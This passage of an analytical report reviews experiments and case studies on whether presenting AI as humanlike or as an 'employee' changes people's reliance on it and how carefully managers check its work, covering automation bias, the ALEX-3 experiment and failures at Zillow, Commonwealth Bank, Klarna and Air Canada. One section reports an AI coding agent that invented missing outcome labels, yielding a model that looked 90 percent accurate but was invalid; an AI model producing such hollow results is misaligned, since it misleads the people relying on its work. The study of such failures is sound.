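Sánchez Olszewski recorded decisions in a setting closer to office work, asking 750 British and American members of an online panel to act as recruiters and decide which job candidates to interview. For each candidate, they saw grades, work experience and a recommendation from a statistical model that was right 83 percent of the time. Some participants received the recommendation from "Maya", shown with a woman's photo, others from a robot called ZAX-D2, and the rest from "AI".

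Maya's name and photo do not appear to have made people noticeably more likely to follow the advice. Among participants who passed both attention checks, those with Maya agreed with the model 4 percentage points less often than those whose adviser was just called "AI" (p = 0.039). For the robot, the difference was 3.6 points (p = 0.072). Since the two identities had almost the same effect, humanlikeness is probably not the reason. Neither difference was significant in the full sample. About half the participants had failed at least one check, and the study ran twelve such comparisons, so one result at this level could easily be chance.

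Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, varied how AI was presented but not the system itself. Participants watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. In the first study, with 470 people, the companion video led viewers to credit the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. However, trust in the models' output was higher among viewers of the tool video (4.77 on a seven-point scale) than among viewers of the companion video (4.31).

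The second study tested reliance. For each of eight difficult factual questions, 604 participants read a response from a fictitious AI system called Theta and then chose between two possible answers. Half of Theta's responses were wrong. Independently of that, half contained a contradiction, such as a statement that divers can visit a sunken city followed by a statement that diving there is banned.

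The videos again changed what people believed about AI, but had no significant effect on how often they gave the same answer as Theta, which was 74 to 77 percent of the time in all four groups. The machine video did make people more sensitive to contradictions. Its viewers agreed with 87 percent of consistent responses and 57 percent of inconsistent ones, a gap of 30 points, compared with 23 points across all participants. That video also explained how a language model produces text, so its viewers may have been more alert because of that explanation rather than because the AI seemed less human.

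Comparisons between AI and real people also suggest that humanlikeness has limited influence on reliance. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies in which participants dealt with either a person or an artificial partner that performed equally well. Participants rated the artificial partners as less competent and less likeable, but relied on them about as much as on people. If participants rely no more on an actual person, on average, then giving a machine a human name seems unlikely to increase reliance much. However, the studies covered very different situations, and the paper did not compare humanlike AI with machinelike AI.

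### Acting on wrong advice

The experiments on humanlike presentation measured four kinds of outcome, and few got beyond the first two.

| Study and cue | Impressions | Stated trust | Acting on advice | Acting on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues: design and sociability | More humanlike, no more competent | No general change | Not measured; points sent in the trust game unchanged | Not measured |
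| Reani and colleagues: photo, name and writing style | More humanlike | No significant change | Not measured | Not measured |
| *Believing Anthropomorphism*: voice | More humanlike, answers seem more accurate | No significant change in overall trustworthiness | Not measured | Not measured |
| Kadambi and colleagues: warmth | More humanlike | Higher | Not measured | Not measured |
| *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*: product description | Not measured | No general preference | Not measured | Not measured |
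| Sánchez Olszewski: name and photo | Not reported | Not reported | No increase, possibly a small decrease | Not reported separately |
| Chen and colleagues: companion video | More mental capacities | Lower than after the tool video | No significant change | Wrong answers included, but no separate result for each video |

Only the last column can show over-reliance. Firms want their staff to follow correct advice, so more agreement with an AI system may be an improvement. In the hiring experiment, following the model's advice would be right 83 percent of the time, and rejecting it at random would be right 17 percent of the time. If Maya really reduced agreement by 4 points, and the extra disagreements were random, accuracy would fall by about 2.6 points (0.04 × 66), and the humanlike identity would have caused too little reliance.

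Of these seven studies, only the one by Chen and colleagues was designed to test reliance on wrong answers, and its main analysis does not show whether the companion video made people accept more of them. A large effect is unlikely because total agreement hardly changed. If people had accepted more wrong answers after the video, they would also have had to reject more right ones, and the questions were so obscure that few people could have told right answers from wrong ones.

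People accepted many of Theta's wrong answers. They agreed with it on about 71 percent of the questions it got right and 80 percent of those it got wrong, so their own answers were right about 45 percent of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Some of them probably shared Theta's misconceptions and would have made the same mistakes alone. People who had watched a video about machines agreed with Theta about as often as those who had watched one about companions. A fluent explanation may be enough to persuade people, whether or not they think of its source as humanlike.

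The main evidence that humanlike cues change reliance is still the comparison by Dreyfuss and Raux, in which more people delegated everything to a named assistant than to a "black box", though the "black box" label may itself have put people off. Their participants delegated repeatedly and saw the results, so a persona may affect how people generalise from success at one task to another. People have little chance to generalise in this way during a short conversation or after a single piece of advice.

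### From online participants to professionals

Almost all the participants in these experiments were students or members of online panels, and even the recruiters were only playing a role. Professionals know more about their field and are accountable for their mistakes. In the financial study, each extra point of perceived humanlikeness was associated with about 0.25 points more cognitive trust among people with little financial knowledge, but only 0.17 points more among those with greater knowledge. Specialists may therefore respond less to a persona than the public does, but this evidence is weak because participants rated their own knowledge and the figures are correlations.

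However, the person who approves an AI agent may not be a specialist in the work it will do. A finance director choosing a customer-service agent, for example, may know very little about why customers ask for refunds, and would then be more like the novice investors than the knowledgeable ones. Customer-service staff would be better judges of the agent's answers, but they may have no say in the purchase.

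Low stakes could also make the experiments misleading. People who chat about food or answer trivia questions have little reason to think hard about reliability, so superficial cues should influence them more than they would a careful professional. A busy manager who approves routine output, though, may pay no more attention than a panel member does. None of these experiments lasted longer than a single session, but a manager may work with the same assistant for months. In that time, the novelty of its persona could wear off, or the manager could start treating it as one of the team.

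## Do people check AI work less when it is presented as a colleague's?

A manager who sees an AI agent as one of the team may stop reading its work closely, even without overrating its reliability. But people also check ordinary machines poorly, and did so long before any were presented as colleagues. So humanlikeness can explain only the difference in how people check the same AI system when it is presented as a colleague rather than as software.

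### Automation bias with plain machines

Psychologists first studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) supplied much of the vocabulary. Misuse means relying on automation too much, and disuse means neglecting it when it would help. Abuse means that managers or designers automate a job without considering how well people can do the work that remains, which is close to over-delegation by a firm.

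Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's recommendation although better evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), an experiment with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems. They missed events that the computer failed to announce, and did worse at monitoring than participants without it. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both their training and fully accurate instruments.

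A manager who reviews an AI agent's work can make the same errors. The manager makes an error of omission if they don't notice that the agent left a cost out of a budget. They make an error of commission if they agree with the agent's recommendation to pay an invoice even though the purchase order in front of them shows a lower price.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review, Parasuraman and Manzey report that people monitor automation worst when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and novices show complacency and bias, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent them. In an experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that participants showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A label that makes reviewers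 feel less accountable could therefore increase automation bias.

Nobody presented the computer in the flight simulator as a colleague, so automation bias does not require humanlikeness. A humanlike presentation might increase the bias, or it might reduce it if people read a colleague's draft more critically than they read an instrument.

### Why people check a good system less

Better AI can make people check less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the CVs, more often simply accepted the recommendation, and made less accurate assessments than recruiters with the worse AI.

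A reviewer's incentives can produce this result. Suppose that a system succeeds at rate p, that a reviewer finds a share d of its errors at a personal effort of e, and that each missed error costs the reviewer b in blame or extra work. Checking is worth the reviewer's effort when

(1 − p) × d × b > e.

In the invented example from the first section, the system succeeds 90 percent of the time. The reviewer finds half of its errors at a cost of 1 per task, so b must exceed 20. Each corrected error is worth 100 to the firm, so a review that costs 1 brings the firm 5 on average. But a reviewer who expects to bear less than a fifth of the damage has no selfish reason to check. If the system's success rate rises to 98 percent, b must exceed 100, and the review is barely worth its cost even to the firm.

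People may therefore check less because they think the system is better (a higher p) or because they feel less responsible for its mistakes (a lower b). Neither reason requires the system to seem human. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, workers delegate whenever the effort they save outweighs the expected loss to the organisation, so they delegate some tasks that the organisation would prefer them to do themselves. *Delegation and Verification under AI* reaches a similar conclusion about rational workers with no psychological bias. It adds that tiny differences in workers' ability to verify output can lead to very different behaviour, with some delegating too much and checking too little.

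### Professionals using language models

Professionals make such errors with language models too. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those who worked without AI.

AI agents produce longer pieces of work, which are harder to check. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists as they used an AI agent, GitHub Copilot running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The participants had half an hour to build a model to predict which employees would leave a company. The data contained no record of who had left, and this was stated in the instructions.

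When the researchers simply gave the agent the instructions, it made up the missing information. It labelled some employees as leavers based on certain variables, then used the same variables to predict the labels. The resulting model appeared to be at least 90 percent accurate, but it could not predict whether anyone would actually leave. Of the 20 notebooks participants submitted, 15 presented a trained model, and 11 of those had this flaw.

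Participants who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were also more likely to submit an invalid solution. Those who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better. Experts more often divided the problem into parts and examined what the agent had done, and they finished less in the time available. The study had 20 participants and no group working without AI, so it cannot show how many errors the agent caused. Someone working without the agent might have made the same mistake, or might not have finished a model.

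Workers sometimes know they have not checked AI work enough. The newsletter Confluence (2026) reports on a survey of 6,000 office workers by Glean, a company that sells workplace AI. Among those who used AI, 69 percent admitted passing on work they could not explain or believed was wrong. A humanlike system had not necessarily deceived these workers, and some of them did not trust the work they passed on.

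### AI agents on organisation charts

Some firms go well beyond naming a chatbot and present AI as an employee. A logistics executive told Wiles, Hsu and colleagues about an AI agent with a job description and performance targets "just like anyone else" (*Putting AI on the Org Chart*, 2026). The bank BNY Mellon says that "digital employees" work on its payments team. The software company Lattice announced in 2024 that it would train and manage AI "employees" like human ones, but it withdrew part of the plan after criticism (Rogelberg, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, 2026).

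Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Thirty-one percent said their organisation's leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 percent said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisation chart or a workflow chart, which shows who does what.

The 23 percent is a share of managers, and the share of firms is probably lower. The researchers recruited the managers through a network of paid experts, and a third of them worked for companies with more than 5,000 employees. Wiles and colleagues also cite surveys in which 23 to 35 percent of organisations had adopted AI agents. If 23 percent of all firms listed AI agents on a chart, that would be most, and perhaps all, of the firms that use them. Some managers may also have understood the question broadly, since it defined AI agents as software "or tools that take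 on tasks or roles".

### The experiment with ALEX-3

About a week after the survey, Wiles and colleagues invited the same managers to an experiment, and 857 took part. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check and analysed the results of the other 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Human-resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets.

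All managers in the same field saw the same documents, but the researchers randomly assigned each manager one of three accounts of who had drafted them. Some managers were told that they had used an AI tool to produce the drafts. Others were told that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The rest were told that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee in the same position.

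The researchers measured the quality of each review with a score called F1. It combines precision, the share of flagged passages that really contain an error, with recall, the share of all errors that the manager found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the documents contain 17 errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of them correctly. Precision is 7/10, recall is 7/17 and F1 is 0.52. Missing errors and flagging correct text can therefore both lower a manager's score.

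Afterwards, managers decided whether to ask for another reviewer. Almost everyone asked when there was no penalty for doing so, so the researchers relied on a second version that penalised unnecessary requests. Managers also divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders and the AI system.

The table shows how results for ALEX-3 differed from those for the AI tool. The second column gives the baseline for managers whose firms already list AI agents on a chart.

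| Outcome | AI tool, firms that list agents | Change with ALEX-3, all managers | Change, firms that do not list agents | Change, firms that list agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review score (F1, out of 100) | 44 | −0.3 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Asked for further review despite the possible penalty | 50% | +2.2 points | −3.1 points | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | −1.5 points | +0.5 points | −9.3 points |
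| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | +3.1 points | +1.7 points | +8.4 points |

Across all managers, none of these changes was significant at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent confidence interval for the review score runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 3, so a large general effect on checking is unlikely. However, about a quarter of the managers in the AI-tool group later gave the wrong answer when asked who had drafted the documents, which may have hidden a small effect.

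On average, managers found about 41 percent of the errors, whether the work was presented as an AI tool's, an AI employee's or a person's. Automation bias therefore cannot explain most of their misses, because they would have missed about as many errors in a colleague's work.

In firms that list AI agents, by contrast, managers who believed that ALEX-3 had written the documents reviewed them less well, asked for more review and assigned less of the responsibility to themselves. If such firms employed the same share of managers in the experiment as in the survey, these results come from about 190 people, or just over 60 for each supposed author. Estimates from so few people are imprecise. Judging by the published standard errors, the review score could have fallen by anywhere from almost nothing to about 13 points, and requests for review could have risen by about 8 to 36 points.

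### No more authority for an AI employee

Managers did not want to give an AI system significantly more authority when it was presented as an employee. Wiles and colleagues asked what powers a firm should give an assistant like the one in their experiment. In the AI-tool group, 42.5 percent recommended letting it make at least some decisions without human intervention. The share was 5.6 percentage points higher for ALEX-3, the AI employee, which was not a significant difference. For a human employee with a similar name, it was 23 points higher than for the AI tool, so the survey question was sensitive enough to pick up a difference. This is some evidence against the idea that AI employee framing leads to over-delegation by making the system seem more capable.

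The framing also did not change how managers would spend money. When asked to choose between hiring staff and spending the same amount on improving the AI system, 88 percent of the AI-tool group chose the AI, as did almost the same share of the ALEX-3 group. The results on authority and spending were no different in firms that list agents.

The confidence interval for authority still allows for an increase of up to about 13 points, and managers were recommending a policy in a survey, not approving a real system. But the framing raised the share who said they would feel comfortable managing an AI employee by 11 points, from 58 percent. They evidently got a little more used to the idea without wanting to give the system more power.

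The experiment therefore provides little evidence that humanlikeness leads managers to delegate more, but some evidence that it weakens the review of work they have already delegated, though only in firms that put AI agents on an org chart.

### How the press reported the experiment

Many readers will have seen this result reported without its limits. O'Donnell (2026) writes in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* that people caught 18 percent fewer errors when the work supposedly came from an AI employee. Rogelberg and Confluence also describe weaker checking as a general effect. None of the three mentions that the effect appeared only among managers whose firms list AI agents, or that the framing did not significantly change how much authority managers would give AI.

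The 18 percent figure also appears in the Boston Consulting Group's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), a *Harvard Business Review* article by the study's four authors and a colleague. The summary attributes the figure to a study of more than 1,200 managers and does not mention the subgroup. The March 2026 paper gives 16 percent.

The two figures may measure different things. The 16 percent figure is the fall in F1, a score that also penalizes false alarms, which dropped by 6.9 points from 44. The share of errors that managers found fell by 7.1 points from 37 percent, a decline of about 19 percent. The 18 percent figure is closer to this decline and may come from a slightly different analysis of the same data.

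Later versions of the paper have not changed the result much. Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, cites a version published on 1 July that found a 16 percent decline. Heil, in the November 2026 newsletter article *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, cites a still later version that found 17 percent. Dunham and Heil both note that the effect is limited to firms that list agents, as do PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* and Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*.

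Managers' average review scores were practically the same for the human employee and the AI tool, which contradicts Krass's further claim that managers checked most carefully when they thought a person had done the work. In the March paper, the framing had no significant effect on managers' worries about AI replacing them, either on average or in firms that list agents, although Rogelberg reports that managers in the AI-employee group were 7 percent more worried. In the survey, managers whose leaders describe AI as a teammate did report more concern about their jobs, but this is a correlation, and such firms may give their staff other reasons to worry.

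### Lost responsibility or too much trust

Managers in firms that list agents seem to have checked ALEX-3's work less because they no longer felt that its mistakes were theirs, rather than because they thought it was good. Excess trust should have made them more confident in the documents and less interested in a second opinion, but they asked for further review much more often, and their confidence in signing off did not rise significantly. Wiles took the same view in an interview with Dunham, saying of these managers, "It's not that they necessarily think it's so good".

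The answers about responsibility are consistent with this. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that when an AI system makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Krass quotes another manager, at an organisation where people respond to errors by asking why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake. A firm can train, move or dismiss an employee who keeps making mistakes, but Kevin faces no such consequences. Holding the agent responsible therefore has no practical effect unless someone else accepts the responsibility.

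However, managers assigned responsibility only after finishing the review. A manager who knows they reviewed the work poorly has a reason to blame its author, and an AI employee is easy to blame. The weaker review could therefore have caused the shift in responsibility, rather than resulted from it.

The extra requests for review are also less clearly an attempt to pass the buck than they first appear. Managers who asked for another reviewer gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. If a manager's chance of having caught fewer than half is q, the expected gain from asking is

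3q − 3(1 − q) = 6q − 3,

which is positive when q is above one half. In firms that list agents, managers found about 37 percent of the errors when they thought a tool had drafted the documents and about 30 percent when they thought ALEX-3 had. Asking was therefore probably the right choice for most of them.

When managers thought they were reviewing ALEX-3's work, the share whose decision about asking for help matched their actual performance rose from about 51 to 68 percent. They may have read the documents less carefully, known it, and asked for help for that reason. This is hard to reconcile with excess trust, since people who overrate a system should also overrate their review of it. It is consistent with managers feeling less responsible, but also with their being unsure how to review an AI employee's work. Asking may also protect the manager, because a request "creates a record that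 the manager did not sign off alone", according to a passage Heil quotes from the latest version of the paper.

Further review could make up for the weaker checking. Suppose every request for help leads to a second review, which finds 37 percent of the remaining errors. With the AI tool, the first reviewer finds 37 percent of errors and half of the managers ask for help, so the two reviews find about 49 percent of all errors. With ALEX-3, the first reviewer finds only 30 percent but 72 percent of managers ask for help, so the total is again about 49 percent. If the label also affects the second reviewer, who then finds only 30 percent of the remaining errors, the total falls to about 45 percent.

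In the first case, the quality of the work stays the same, but the firm pays for 44 percent more second reviews. Wiles and colleagues did not observe second reviews, so they cannot say how much worse the final documents would have been. In practice, a second reviewer may miss the same difficult errors as the first, or assume the first already dealt with them.

Weaker checking matters most when a firm's decision to delegate depends on the review. In the invented example, review raises the success rate from 90 to 95 percent, and the firm gains 1 per task by delegating instead of using its staff. If the reviewer finds 19 percent fewer errors, the success rate falls to about 94 percent, which is the delegation threshold, and almost all of the gain disappears. A firm that set up the system expecting a 95 percent success rate may not notice the drop, because the reviewer still signs off on every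 task.

### Is the organisation chart responsible?

Wiles and colleagues argue that presenting AI as an employee matters where the framing is credible. A manager who has never seen an AI agent on an organisation chart may treat ALEX-3 as something made up for the experiment, while a manager who works with such agents takes the label seriously. This would explain why the effect is absent elsewhere, and would mean that it could spread as more firms list agents on their charts.

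But the researchers randomly assigned only the framing. Firms decided for themselves whether to list AI agents, and the firms that did so differ in other ways:

| Share of managers | Firms that do not list agents | Firms that list agents |
|---|---|---|
| Company has more than 10,000 employees | 17% | 31% |
| Respondent is a manager, not a director or executive | 30% | 43% |
| Direct superior encourages AI use | 53% | 71% |
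| Organisation presents AI as a tool | 56% | 76% |
| Organisation presents AI as a teammate | 24% | 51% |
| Organisation discourages AI use | 9% | 18% |

Wiles and colleagues tested whether daily AI use, working in the technology industry or company size could explain the result, but none of these produced the same pattern. They did not report a similar test for seniority, although junior managers may be more used to passing difficult work upwards. Statistical tests also cannot rule out unmeasured differences, such as how strictly a firm punishes mistakes.

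Experience with AI agents is perhaps the most important of these. Firms that list agents presumably use them more, and their managers may have learned that the agents' work is usually good enough to need only a quick look. Seeing the name ALEX-3 could then prompt managers to look only quickly out of habit, which has little to do with seeing AI as human. This would be the same effect Dell'Acqua found among recruiters, and it could also occur in a firm that calls its agents software.

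The descriptions also differed in more than humanlikeness. The finance managers in the AI-tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and it is reasonable to check a new tool more carefully. The human employee had also been on the team for six months, and managers did not review that employee's work any worse. This counts against time on the team as the whole explanation, though people may draw different conclusions from six months with a person and six months with software. The tool's users had also produced the drafts themselves, whereas ALEX-3 had produced its own. A manager could feel less responsible for work that somebody else delegated to a machine, whatever the machine is called.

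The last row of the table raises a different doubt. Managers who said that their firm lists AI agents were also more likely to say that it presents AI as a tool, presents AI as a teammate, and discourages AI use. Large companies can send mixed messages, but this group may also include a disproportionate number of people who tend to agree with any survey statement. If so, membership in the group depends partly on how people answer surveys rather than on what their firms do.

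The differences between groups could also be due to chance. Wiles and colleagues examined four main outcomes and divided the managers in four ways, by organisation chart, AI use, industry and company size, so they had sixteen chances to find that the framing affected groups differently. A strict correction for sixteen tests requires a p-value below about 0.003. The published estimates imply p-values of about 0.03 for the difference in review scores and 0.004 for the difference in requests for review. Because the correction is too strict when outcomes are related, the result for requests is still fairly convincing. The result for review quality, which matters more for over-delegation, is weaker.

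A plan published in advance could have shown that the researchers expected the effect in this group. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), does not mention organisation charts, and the detailed analysis plan is not public. Heil writes that this grouping was not the main one the researchers had planned.

A firm with many AI agents could test the explanation by listing a random selection of them on its organisation chart and planting errors in the work of both listed and unlisted agents. If managers found fewer of the errors in the listed agents' work, the listing would be the cause, because the systems and the managers' experience with them would otherwise be the same.

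## What failed deployments show about the cause

Firms rarely run experiments like that, but they often have to explain a badly failed deployment in public. Five such cases involve the property website Zillow, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the Swedish payments company Klarna, Air Canada, and an entrepreneur who used a coding agent from the software company Replit. In each case, what did the firm delegate, what did it know about the system's reliability, and what went wrong? Did the people in charge describe the system in human terms, and would cost pressure or poor testing be enough to explain the outcome?

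### Zillow's home-buying algorithm

Zillow delegated too much to software that had nothing humanlike about it. In 2018, the company started Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes, repaired them and resold them, using software to forecast each home's sale price. Zillow's published estimate, the Zestimate, is a dollar figure on a web page, with no face, voice or conversation. In February 2021, the company went further and made that figure its opening cash offer for eligible homes.

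Zillow knew a good deal about how accurate these estimates were. In 2021, it put the Zestimate's median error at about 2 percent for homes on the market and about 7 percent for other homes. The 7 percent figure was more relevant because Zillow Offers bought mainly from owners who had not yet listed their homes.

Even 7 percent was probably too favourable, because owners could refuse an offer. Suppose the software values two homes at $300,000 each, but one is worth $280,000 and the other $320,000. The estimates are right on average, but only the owner of the cheaper home is likely to accept, and Zillow overpays by $20,000. Inspections reduce this problem but don't remove it, so a firm that tests its software on all homes will overestimate how well it works on the homes it buys.

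In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. That November it announced it would close its home-buying business, write down the value of its homes by $304 million and cut about a quarter of its staff. Rich Barton, then the chief executive, said house prices were far less predictable than Zillow had expected.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported later that month that Zillow had raised its offers to catch up with a larger rival, Opendoor, in an effort called Project Ketchup. Some of the loss therefore came from managers' desire to grow faster rather than their faith in the software. Opendoor's purchases were also a poor guide to whether such forecasts were good enough, since the company lost about $1.4 billion in 2022 as the housing market weakened.

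Competition and optimism about forecasting explain what happened at Zillow, so a firm can delegate too much, at great expense, without seeing its system as humanlike. Seeing a system as humanlike may still contribute when the system talks to people, as Commonwealth Bank's did.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In June 2025, Commonwealth Bank put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. The bot asked callers what they needed and passed them to a specialist where appropriate (iTnews, *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*). It also handled identification and balance checks (MPA, *Brokers raise AI concerns as Commonwealth Bank wields the axe*). At the end of July, the bank announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week (ITPro gives both figures). It withdrew the cuts in August.

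The bank had at most two months of results when it made the decision, and the saving it claimed was small. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) puts the contact centre's volume at about 50,000 calls a day, or 250,000 to 350,000 a week, depending on how busy weekends are. A reduction of 2,000 is less than 1 percent of that weekly volume. Information Age reports 2,400 contact-centre staff, or roughly 100 to 150 calls per person per week. On these figures, 2,000 calls are the work of 14 to 19 people rather than 45.

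This estimate is rough because the figures come from different dates and some of the staff may not answer phones. The bot could also save time on calls that still reached a person. If an average call lasts six minutes, taking seven seconds off each one would save the work of 45 people out of 2,400. But a 2 percent rise in calls would cancel that saving.

Calls did rise, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union says the bank was offering staff overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones while it made the cuts. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and says managers then admitted they had not properly considered that the increase would last for months.

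The union was a party to the dispute, but the bank's own statement is consistent with the union's account. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that it should have been more thorough. It apologised and let the 45 employees keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave with a redundancy payment.

So the bank seems to have misjudged how many people would phone, not how well the bot would handle them. Neither the bank nor the union blamed the reversal on wrong answers from the bot. The bank may have been right to delegate the calls, but it was wrong to cut the staff.

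The bank also did not describe the bot as a replacement for a whole employee. A spokesperson told iTnews that automating simple queries let staff concentrate on those that "need empathy and experience". The bot had a voice, but its reported name, Bumblebee, was not a human one. Seeing the bot as humanlike is unlikely to have misled the bank about balance checks, which ordinary software has handled reliably for decades.

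Cost pressure is a simpler explanation. The union accused the bank of using AI as a cover for cutting jobs. Cyber Daily reports that the bank also cut 304 jobs in Australia and created 110 in India, in a year of record profits. The case is therefore evidence against the idea that the bank automated too much because managers saw AI as humanlike, whether they believed their forecast of calls or only found it convenient.

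The bank kept using AI after the reversal. By July 2026, it had a new customer-service platform, built with Microsoft, that handled more than two million conversations a month. The bank told Tarre that 84.6 percent of self-service messaging conversations in May ended without moving to another channel. That figure excludes phone calls and does not measure how many customers got the right answer. The platform passes customers to a person when their language suggests that they are vulnerable, and it follows a fixed procedure for regulated matters such as fraud disputes.

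Since the failure, more human language has appeared at the bank's data business, CommBank iQ, which is building AI tools that it calls "virtual analysts" and digital "team-mates", according to iTnews' *CommBank iQ is putting AI to work on its core dataset*. These terms can't explain the decision of July 2025, because they came later and describe a different system.

### Klarna and the work of 700 agents

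Klarna compared its AI with people from the start. In February 2024, it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, according to OpenAI's *Klarna*. Customers were as satisfied as with human agents, repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent, and customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

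These measurements come from Klarna's own tasks, so they are better evidence than a demonstration. But they cover a single month and average over all kinds of inquiry. Suppose nine in ten chats are simple. If satisfaction rises by 2 points on those and falls by 18 points on the complicated ones, the average stays the same. A company that looked only at the average would see no reason to keep people on the complicated cases.

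The comparison with 700 agents measures how much work the assistant does, although it sounds like a claim that the assistant can do an agent's job. If 700 people shared 2.3 million conversations in a month, each would handle about 3,300, or one every three minutes of an eight-hour day. They could do that only if they handled several chats at once or if many of the chats were very short. A company that pays for call centres may count in agents simply because it counts its costs that way.

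The announcement seems to have changed how Klarna and other companies thought about hiring. Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant's apparent success had fundamentally changed how Klarna recruits. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, writes in *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* that every company it talks to wants to know how to get "the Klarna customer support thing". Sequoia has invested in Klarna and is surely exaggerating, but a belief can spread this way as companies learn from their rivals. The other companies had seen one month of results, which Klarna had chosen to publish.

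In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when it organised its customer service, and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. He said of the company's use of AI to cut costs, "we probably over indexed a little bit on that" (Reuters, *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025).

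Klarna kept using AI, though many accounts present this as the company giving up on it. Klarna had cut its workforce from 5,000 to 3,800, and Reuters found just over two dozen vacancies on its jobs page. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). A year later, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a new AI assistant that finds products and buys them for customers.

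Klarna's accounts give some support to its claims of savings. Wayt reports in *Klarna's AI Savings* that customer service and operations cost $140 million in the first nine months of 2024, 14 percent less than a year earlier, while revenue rose by 23 percent. The cost per dollar of revenue therefore fell by about 30 percent. But Klarna's results for the third quarter of 2025 show these costs rising 20 percent from a year earlier, from $44 million to $53 million. The figures cover more than the assistant, so they don't show how much it saved or how much the extra staff cost.

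Klarna was probably right to delegate most of the work, but it probably delegated more than it should have. Without figures on the loss of quality, nobody outside the company can say how large the mistake was. The case fits human projection if good results on routine chats persuaded managers that the assistant could also handle difficult ones. It fits the rival account at least as well, because Siemiatkowski himself blamed the emphasis on cost. People also still handled a third of the chats in the first month, whereas a firm that projected fully would have given all of them to the assistant.

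Klarna's public language is also weak evidence of what its managers believed. Wayt describes the company's talk about AI as part of a rebranding before a possible stock-market listing. Klarna went public in September 2025. It had also presented quarterly results through an AI-generated avatar of Siemiatkowski. This shows that the company wanted investors to associate it with AI, but it is little evidence that managers saw AI as humanlike.

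### Air Canada's chatbot

People accuse Air Canada more often than any other company of treating a chatbot as a person. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares. According to the chatbot's answer, customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied for the discount and did not get it.

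In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was for the difference in fares and the rest for interest and tribunal fees. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

Air Canada told the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", and it included its chatbot among them. Rivers summed up the argument as implying that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just part of the website. News reports often present Rivers's summary as something Air Canada itself said.

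This case is weak evidence for the second route by which humanlikeness could do harm, in which a firm stops feeling responsible for what its AI does. The airline made the argument after the mistake, when it had a reason to deny liability, and the ruling does not show that anyone thought this way when deploying the chatbot. Daly (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, notes that an employee represented the airline and that it is unclear whether this person had any legal training, so the argument may have been one employee's idea.

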